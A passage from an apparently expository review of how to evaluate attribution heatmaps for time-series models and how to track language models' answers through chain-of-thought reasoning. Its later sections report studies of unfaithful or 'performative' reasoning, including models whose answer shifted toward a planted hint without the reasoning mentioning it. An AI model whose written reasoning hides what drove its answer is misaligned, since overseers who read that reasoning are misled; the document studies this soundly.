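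They tried two alternatives. In one, overwriting stops once the real values have moved a set number of standard deviations from the first overwritten value. The other adds a fixed budget, so the analyst continues down the ranking until every method has the same number of overwritten values. They report that the choice can lead to very different conclusions about which method is best.

How the damage is measured also matters. Tonekaboni and colleagues measured how far the model's AUC fell. For a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, removing the 50 readings that FIT ranked highest lowered the AUC by .133, compared with .095 for the next best method, occlusion. They ran this test on patients whose predicted risk had changed by more than .85, which suits a method that scores changes. For a model that predicts treatments, the AUC fell by .050 with FIT and .072 with GradSHAP.

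Jang and colleagues argue that a fall in accuracy is the wrong thing to measure, because accuracy depends on the true labels as well as on the model. Suppose a model relies on a misleading reading. An explanation that identifies this reading is correct, but removing the reading may improve accuracy, so the explanation would score badly. Measuring how much the prediction changes avoids this problem.

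### Effects that cancel out

Jang and colleagues found a flaw in that measure too. Suppose four readings contribute +.3, −.3, +.05 and +.05 to a patient's risk, and the contributions simply add up. A good method ranks the first two highest. If the analyst removes both at once, the risk doesn't change, so the method scores zero. A poor method that ranks the two small contributions highest gets a better score of .1.

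They demonstrated the flaw on records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays in Boston. When they ranked readings by the absolute size of their integrated gradients and removed the top 10%, 97.4% of the model's classifications stayed the same. When they kept the signs in the ranking, so that the removed readings all pushed the prediction in the same direction, only 85.5% stayed the same. On this test the signed ranking beat every specialised method they compared it with, although it used the same attributions as the ranking by absolute size.

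Their solution is to remove readings one at a time and add up the size of every change. Writing x_k for the record without its k highest-ranked readings, the cumulative prediction difference (CPD) after K removals is

CPD = Σ ‖F(x_k) − F(x_(k+1))‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences over the classes. In the example, the good method now gets .3 + .3 = .6 and the poor one gets .05 + .05 = .1. (With two classes, the formula doubles both figures.) A companion measure, cumulative prediction preservation (CPP), removes the lowest-ranked readings first, so lower values are better. On CPD, the unsigned ranking scored .342 and the signed one .248, which reverses the earlier result.

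Without the absolute values, the sum would telescope to the net change, as step differences do. CPD instead measures the total movement up and down, so it can give a higher score to a ranking that alternates between positive and negative readings. Jang and colleagues warn against using the signs to choose such an order.

CPD also does not measure whether an explanation gets the direction of each effect right. It depends only on the order in which the analyst removes the readings, so a method that reversed every sign but got the sizes right would score the same as a perfect one. This is a serious gap when the explanation is meant to show what raised or lowered a patient's risk.

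### Results on intensive-care records

Kim and colleagues applied these measures to changes in predictions. They compared SWING, their method based on integrated gradients between real windows, with 14 others on MIMIC-III. The model was an LSTM that uses 48 hours of data to predict whether the patient will die within the next 24. Each explanation covered the change from one hour to the next, and they removed 50 readings by carrying earlier values forward. CPD and CPP in the table are multiplied by 1,000, as in the paper. The last column is the correlation between a reading's attribution and the change in the output when that reading is removed.

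| Method | CPD (higher is better) | CPP (lower is better) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWING | 23.87 | 17.76 | .40 |
| WinIT | 19.64 | 29.22 | .21 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.42 | 33.55 | .17 |
| Dynamask | 11.72 | 53.07 | .04 |
| FIT | 3.40 | 35.52 | .06 |

SWING leads clearly on all three, but the effects are tiny. Its CPD corresponds to a total change of .024 across both classes, or about .012 in the predicted risk of death, because most predictions barely change from one hour to the next. When predictions changed by at least .1, SWING scored 397, WinIT 341 and integrated gradients 281, which is the same order with smaller relative gaps. If these cases came from the same sample, the averages imply that they made up less than 1% of it. The main results therefore mostly concern hours when a doctor would have had little reason to ask for an explanation.

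SWING doesn't score best on every measure. Kim and colleagues also tested attributions averaged over neighbouring prediction times. On that version of CPD, WinIT beat SWING by 24.87 to 22.27. On the matching version of CPP (lower is better), FIT had the best score of all 15 methods, 12.07 against SWING's 18.20. On the delayed-spike data, WinIT had a CPD of 427 and SWING 318. When the two predictions were 24 hours apart, SWING scored 41.07, behind ordinary integrated gradients at 45.75 and TIMING, a variant of integrated gradients that Jang and colleagues developed, at 58.83.

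At the same 24-hour gap, Kim and colleagues tried a simplified SWING that uses only the previous window as each window's baseline. As the three-weight example showed, the credits from this version don't generally add up to the change in the prediction. Its CPD was still much higher than the full method's (55.01 against 41.07), though its CPP was worse. A high CPD therefore doesn't show that an explanation's credits add up to the right total.

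The value that replaces a removed reading has a large effect on CPD. With the same method, data and type of network, CPD for SWING's attributions was 12.98 with values carried forward, 14.85 with averages and 28.12 with zeros. Kim and colleagues attribute the higher figures to unrealistic inputs that exaggerate the differences in the predictions, so they carry values forward. However, they also report a CPD of 23.87 for SWING with values carried forward, on the same database and type of network, and don't explain the difference from 12.98. CPD figures are therefore best compared only within a single table.

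Carrying values forward creates the same bias here as in DeltaSHAP. Replacing an unchanged reading has no effect, so identifying that reading as important can't improve a ranking's score. The replacement also resembles SWING's baseline, which is the window from one step earlier, whereas integrated gradients started from zeros. All three of CPD's inventors worked on SWING, and the SWING team also designed the extended set of tests. An independent comparison with several replacement values would be more convincing, though these concerns don't make the results wrong.

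### Why FIT's results vary so much

FIT performed much better than the other methods on State in its developers' study, but ranked close to last on CPD in the study by Kim and colleagues. Jang and colleagues also found that it ranked near the bottom on MIMIC-III, with a CPD of .015 compared with .342 for integrated gradients.

Part of the reason is that the studies measured different things. Jang and colleagues removed readings from a complete record and measured the effect on one final prediction, whereas FIT scores how far a reading explained the shift in the prediction when it arrived. The two measures differ in the same way as an occlusion difference and a step difference. For example, an early fever might raise the predicted risk sharply and then become redundant once blood tests confirm an infection. FIT would score the fever highly, even though removing it from the finished record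 would change the final prediction little.

Redundancy within a single hour has a similar effect. If two new readings contain the same information, FIT gives both a high score, but removing either one makes no difference while the other remains.

FIT also depends on the generator that fills in unknown readings. On Switch-Feature, a harder version of State, Tonekaboni and colleagues found that FIT's AUROC was .72 with their trained generator, .53 with values carried forward and .48 with averages, where .5 is chance. Another team's generator may be worse than theirs. Kim and colleagues also had to adapt FIT to changes between windows, so they didn't test exactly the original method.

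FIT's low CPD is good evidence against using FIT to find which readings a current prediction depends on, but weaker evidence against using FIT to find when a prediction shifted and which new reading could have produced the shift.

### Comparison with a randomised model

An explanation of a trained network should change if the network's weights do. Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check based on this idea in 2018. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random ones, one part of the network at a time, and compares the new explanations with the original. If they stay similar, the explanation must come mainly from the input data or from the method itself.

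Tonekaboni and colleagues ran this check on FIT by measuring the rank correlation between the original importance scores and the new ones. The correlation fell as they randomised more of the network, so FIT passed. A method that always ranks readings by age, as the printed formula in *NVExplain* does, would fail.

Passing is a low bar, since a method that produced meaningless numbers from the weights would pass too.

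For heatmaps, the comparison is more useful for finding out where a pattern comes from. Ding and Larson's student model kept most of its accuracy with an untrained recurrent layer, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a striking pattern required training that layer. Two versions of the heatmap are worth drawing, one from a network with a random recurrent layer and a trained final layer, and one from a network with every weight random. If a pattern appears in both, the input sequence and the network's structure are enough to produce it. If it appears only in the first, training the final layer is enough.

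### Explanations five minutes apart

An explanation can also be unstable from one step to the next. Yadav and Subbian (2025) examined this in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, using a model that receives 231 features every five minutes and predicts circulatory failure in the next 12 hours. The model is a transformer, which processes the steps in parallel instead of carrying a hidden state forward, but they restricted it so that each prediction depends only on current and earlier readings.

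Yadav and Subbian applied 14 attribution methods to two patients. For the methods that explain each prediction separately, the maps at two neighbouring steps during circulatory failure differed sharply. They consider this a fault, because a patient's condition shouldn't change much in five minutes. Gradient-based methods also assigned most of the attribution to the current step and almost none to earlier steps, so their maps showed little of what had led up to the failure.

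This matters because, with a linear method, the explanation of a change is the difference between two such maps. If both maps contain large values that shift from step to step, their difference will too, even when the positive and negative values cancel and the prediction hardly changes.

However, even when a patient is stable, the model may respond strongly to one new laboratory result, and a faithful explanation would then have to change abruptly. To distinguish this from a fault in the explanation method, a reader needs to see the two predictions beside the two maps. If the predictions and the readings are nearly identical but the maps are very different, the method is probably at fault, or the model is extremely sensitive to its inputs.

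Yadav and Subbian recommend Dynamask and a related method, ExtremalMask, because the maps from these methods were smoother and highlighted readings shortly before the failure. But Dynamask is trained to produce smooth masks, so their smoothness is no evidence that it describes the model correctly. In Kim and colleagues' tests, on a different model and different data, Dynamask had the worst CPP of all 15 methods, meaning that removing the readings it ranked least important changed the output more than with any other method. The critical-care study judged its maps by eye, for two patients, so it tested plausibility more than faithfulness.

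Yadav and Subbian report that occlusion and similar methods gave credit to readings from after the step being explained. Their model can't use later readings, so that credit can't describe how it works. For any model of this kind, a simple check that needs no judgement is whether readings after step t have an attribution of exactly zero for the prediction at step t.

### Five checks for a heatmap

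These checks need only the ability to rerun the model, apart from the last, which also needs access to its weights.

1. Swap the order of the inputs. In the three-skill model, the student answered A, A and B correctly, and the estimate for A fell by .021 when the answer on B arrived. If the answer on B comes second instead, the estimate for A doesn't change at that step. If it comes first, the estimate rises by .050. A reader who saw only the original chart might conclude that success on B counts against A, when the effect depends on what came before. Swaps should produce sequences that could really occur, since the response to an impossible one may mean little.

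2. Insert an uninformative input. Run the model up to the step before the change, give it a stand-in for the real input and compare the two rows. If the stand-in produces much the same row, the real input didn't cause the change. Try at least two stand-ins, because the result depends on the choice.

3. Plot the logits too. If a run of cells gets paler in probabilities but keeps its colour in logits, the fading comes from the sigmoid. If the cells fade in both charts, the response really is shrinking.

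4. Compare many sequences, chosen at random before looking at any charts. Turn the pattern into something countable, such as how often most predictions fall after a correct answer on a new skill, and count the same thing after correct answers on a skill the student was already practising. If 60 of 100 students show the pattern, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Take one step from each student, because steps from the same student aren't independent.

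5. Draw the same chart for an untrained model, using the same sequence, scale and column order. Repeat it with several sets of random weights, because one random network may produce the pattern by chance. It also helps to retrain the real model from different starting weights. A pattern that appears in only one of five equally accurate models may be real for that model, but it is a poor basis for claims about students or patients.

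## Can language models be read in the same way?

As the "Thanks for all the fish" example showed, a language model's successive output vectors predict different words, so the difference between them doesn't show how a prediction was revised. It can even suggest a change in the wrong direction. Suppose a model is given "The cat sat on" and assigns probabilities to four possible endings: "the mat" (.30), "the sofa" (.30), "a mat" (.10) and "a sofa" (.30). The table shows what changes when the next word is "the".

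| Prediction | After "The cat sat on" | After "The cat sat on the" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next word is "the" | .60 | 0 | −.60 |
| Next word is "a" | .40 | 0 | −.40 |
| Next word is "mat" | 0 | .50 | +.50 |
| Next word is "sofa" | 0 | .50 | +.50 |
| Sentence ends in "mat" | .40 | .50 | +.10 |
| Sentence ends in "sofa" | .60 | .50 | −.10 |

A heatmap of the raw outputs would show the first four rows, where "sofa" rises by .50 even though the sentence has become less likely to end in "sofa". Nearly all of the raw change reflects grammar, because an article fits the fifth position and a noun fits the sixth.

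The remedy is to ask the model the same question after every prefix, such as "How does this sentence end?" or "Which of the four options is correct?" Each column of the heatmap then stands for one possible answer, and the difference between two rows shows how the model's prediction changed.

### Beliefs about the whole sentence

The broadest fixed question is what the complete sentence will be. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, used this question to explain why people find some words harder to process than others. He assumed that a reader assigns a probability to every possible complete sentence, including its grammatical structure, and that a word is harder the more it changes these probabilities. He measured the change as the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old ones, and proved that it equals the word's surprisal, −log P(word | earlier words).

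The proof is short. Let T be a complete sentence that begins with the words read so far, followed by the new word w. Its probability before and after w is

before: P(T) / P(prefix)

after: P(T) / P(prefix, w)

Dividing the second by the first gives P(prefix) / P(prefix, w), which is 1 / P(w | prefix). This ratio is the same for every sentence that is still possible. The divergence is the average of the ratio's logarithm under the new beliefs, and the average of a constant is the constant itself:

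KL(after ‖ before) = log(1 / P(w | prefix)) = −log P(w | prefix)

In the example, the word "the" raises the probabilities of "the mat" and "the sofa" from .30 to .50 each and rules out the other two endings. The divergence is .5 × log(.5/.3) + .5 × log(.5/.3) = .51, and the surprisal is −log .60 = .51.

The result assumes exact conditioning, meaning that the reader removes the sentences that w rules out and rescales the rest without changing their relative probabilities. Levy adds that the context outside the sentence must stay the same while the reader processes the word. A person who reconsiders an earlier word, or gives up on an unlikely interpretation too early, violates the assumption.

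A language model meets the assumption automatically if "beliefs" means the probabilities of possible complete texts, because its next-word probabilities multiply to give those probabilities. The overall size of the change at each word is then the word's surprisal, which can be calculated without a heatmap. But surprisal doesn't show which predictions changed. A rare synonym and a decisive piece of evidence can have the same surprisal, although only the evidence changes the answer to a question.

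Exact conditioning also limits how far a word can raise the probability of any one answer. The new probability is at most the old one divided by P(w | prefix). If the model gave the next word a probability of .90, that word can raise an answer's probability from .50 to no more than .56.

### Early answers

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether this reasoning affects the answer. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question. They then cut each chain short after each sentence in turn, asked for the most likely answer, and checked whether it matched the answer after the full chain.

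The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions. An answer can also change without improving. On a set of logic questions, cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more often than on any task except algebra, but the full reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%.

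These chains averaged four sentences, and the test recorded only whether the top answer matched. A version that uses probabilities appears in *LIFT* (2025), which scores step i of the reasoning by how much the log-probability of the answer drops when step i and everything after it are missing:

s_i = log p(answer | all steps) − log p(answer | steps before i)

This score covers the rest of the chain, so it is the sum of many step differences. Subtracting the next score, s_i − s_(i+1), gives the change in log-probability when step i is added, which is one cell of a heatmap.

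### Answer curves in longer reasoning

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) plotted the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step for eight models. The multiple-choice questions covered common sense, law-school admission tests and graduate-level science. After every step, they added an instruction to answer immediately and recorded the probability of each option.

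Models trained to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger model changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. In the imitating models, the probability of the final answer often rose sharply near the end, frequently at the last step. The chat models' probability curves were mostly flat, except on the hard science questions.

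Such curves rise partly because researchers plot the answer that the model ended up choosing. Suppose a model starts with a probability of .25 on each of four options and ends with a probability of 1 on one of them. The curve for that option must rise from .25 to 1, however the model reasoned. The same applies to *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), where the mean probability of the action that an agent eventually chose rose from .35 in the first tenth of its reasoning to .92 in the last quarter. The timing is more informative. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and almost always before the model committed to an action in its text, with a median lead of 523 tokens (words or pieces of words). A heatmap with a column for every option avoids the selection problem because it also shows the options that lost.

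Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, made models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change. But on multiple-choice and numerical questions, the model left an answer and returned to it within a few sentences about three times per chain of reasoning. The study recorded only the top answer, so a drop in an answer's probability from .51 to .49 could count as a full switch. In a heatmap of step differences, the same drop would be almost white.

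How early a model's answer can be read from partial reasoning also depends on the difficulty of the question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of finding that answer: forcing the model to answer, training a probe (a small classifier) to predict the final answer from the model's internal activations, and asking a second language model whether the text had reached a conclusion. It tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On general-knowledge questions, forced answers and probes were accurate from the start, long before the second model could name the answer. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, although this pattern was much clearer for DeepSeek-R1 than for GPT-OSS.

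Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easy questions performative because the model keeps writing as if it were undecided. But they let the second model reply that the text didn't yet support an answer. That is the right reply when the opening only restates the question, so a gap at that point doesn't show that the text misrepresents anything.

### Forced answers and resampled answers

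An analyst can also let the model continue from each prefix many times and count its final answers. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model, two for each of ten competition mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences each. At every sentence, they forced 100 immediate answers and sampled 100 complete continuations. They then used KL divergence to compare the distribution of answers before and after the sentence.

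In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that five digits with four bits each make 20, overlooking that the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. At sentence 13 it sets out to convert the number to decimal, which eventually leads to the correct answer, 19. In the resampled continuations, the share of correct answers falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12 and then jumps at sentence 13. Forced answers don't show this jump because the model has chosen a better method but hasn't yet calculated anything with it.

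Across all 20 chains, forced answers shifted most at calculations, while resampled answers shifted most at plans and at expressions of doubt such as backtracking. The limit from exact conditioning helps explain this difference. Resampling estimates the distribution of the model's eventual answers, and a calculation can't change that distribution if the model has settled on a method and is certain to write that calculation next. The calculation can still change a forced answer a great deal, because forcing tests what the model can answer now, with the result already in the text.

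Resampling can still understate a sentence's importance. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), reasoning models often regenerate an idea after an analyst removes it, so replacing a sentence once may have little effect even if its idea is essential. The study therefore also measures the effect when the idea is absent from the entire continuation.

In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) describe the method most similar to the prediction-difference heatmap. They applied it to sixteen models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. Every 16 tokens, they sampled 16 continuations and recorded the share that reached each final answer. They measured the change between neighbouring checkpoints as half the L1 norm of a heatmap row.

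They argue that this reveals more than entropy, a common measure of how uncertain a model is. If the probabilities of two answers change from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%, the entropy stays the same, but a heatmap shows changes of −.6 and +.6. In one example, 12 is the more probable answer at first, but 18 later overtakes it. The model and task combinations with the highest accuracy tended to have smaller changes and to settle earlier.

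However, estimates from 16 samples are noisy. If a model is evenly split between two answers and that split doesn't change, two sets of 16 samples will still differ by about .14 on average. This noise adds to the measured change at every checkpoint and is largest when the model is undecided, so some of the extra movement in the less accurate models may be sampling error. More samples would reduce the noise, but a chain of 600 tokens already requires about 600 continuations.

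### Do models update consistently?

Resampled probabilities don't drift on average, because the current probability of an answer is, by definition, the average of its probabilities after everything the model might write next. Forced answers and stated opinions don't have this guarantee, so researchers can test whether they behave like exact conditioning.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, did this for forecasts, debatable opinions and decisions about academic papers. A separate language model rated the belief expressed at the start and end of the reasoning from 0 to 1. They then fitted the line

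change in belief = β_1 × initial belief + β_0

The slope β_1 should be zero under exact conditioning, because an ideal forecaster's predictions don't drift. Positive slopes were widespread, so high initial beliefs tended to rise relative to low ones. Larger slopes went with less accurate forecasts on questions with known outcomes.

Random errors in the initial rating would lower the slope, so they can't explain a positive one. But reasoning often starts tentatively and ends with a firm conclusion, and the rating model may have counted firmer wording as stronger belief. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) describes experiments with simple statistical data in which language models also violated the zero-drift condition. Levy's equality therefore holds for the texts a model would write, but may not hold for the beliefs it states when asked.

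### Interpreting jumps and flat curves

A jump in a forced-answer curve shows that the model answers differently when given one more step of text. As with any step difference, the size of the jump depends on what came before, and the step may only complete earlier work. In an example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the model uses a standard inequality to prove that an expression is at least 16, but the measured probability of the correct answer stays at 0. In the next step, the model writes that the minimum is therefore 16, and the probability jumps to 1. A heatmap would colour only the step that states the conclusion, not the proof before it.

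Forcing an answer is also an intervention that interrupts the model and adds an instruction, so the reply may differ from what the model would have said by itself. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forced answers without any reasoning matched the model's most common free answer on 67% of questions. The probabilities read directly from the model agreed almost perfectly with repeated sampling of the forced answers (a correlation of .982), so the measurement was precise, but on a third of the questions it measured an answer that the model wouldn't usually have given after reasoning. It makes sense to try several wordings of the instruction, and to check that the forced answer after the complete reasoning matches the one the model gave.

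A flat curve can mean that the model settled on its answer early. In another example from *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, the correct answer has a probability of .97 after the first step, and ten further steps of correct arithmetic never change it by more than .03. But a curve can also be flat because the instruction didn't elicit what the model had worked out, as may have happened with the inequality. Lewis-Lim and colleagues add that a model may consider alternatives and return to its first choice.

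A model can give a correct answer early and still change it later. *Drop the Act* (2026) defines the commitment point as the first step at which a forced answer is correct, and labels every later step performative. But a random guess among four options is correct a quarter of the time, and the flips that Datta and colleagues found show that models often leave an answer and return to it. The last change of answer is a safer marker, although an analyst can identify it only after the reasoning has ended. *Drop the Act* also distinguishes between an answer already being recoverable and the written steps causing the model's internal computation.

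The shape of a curve also doesn't show whether the written reasoning leaves out something that influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and examined the cases where the hint changed the answer. In some of the imitating models, the probability of the suggested option rose during reasoning without any mention of the hint. In a model trained by reinforcement learning, the curve was high and flat even when the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning.

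Probes avoid the added instruction, but they may find information that the model doesn't use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to read the carried digits from a model's activations as it added numbers, and they worked well. But when he replaced activations with those from a problem with the opposite carry, the model gave the expected answer in none of the 64 test pairs. He notes that he may have replaced activations in the wrong place.

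### Transformers and recurrent language models

Most of today's language models are transformers. Their output after each token depends only on the prefix, so answer curves work for them as they do for recurrent networks. Recurrent language models and state-space models, a newer design, store information about earlier text in a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer instead keeps separate vectors for all the earlier tokens and can use any of them again through a mechanism called attention.

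Bogdan and colleagues measured this by blocking attention to one sentence and recording how the predictions for later sentences changed. In the base-16 problem, sentence 12 proposes rechecking the answer of 20 bits. Blocking it markedly changed the predictions for sentence 43, which notes the conflict with 19, and sentence 66, which explains the mistake. The method is limited because models don't encounter blocked sentences in training. Its results correlated only weakly with those from resampling, at .20 on average.

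A sentence can therefore leave the answer unchanged when it first appears but affect the answer dozens of sentences later. This can happen in a recurrent model too, but only if the hidden state has preserved the information. An analyst could look for that information by splitting the change in the hidden state into forgetting and writing, as with an LSTM. A transformer has no single state to split, so the analyst has to test its connections to earlier text instead.
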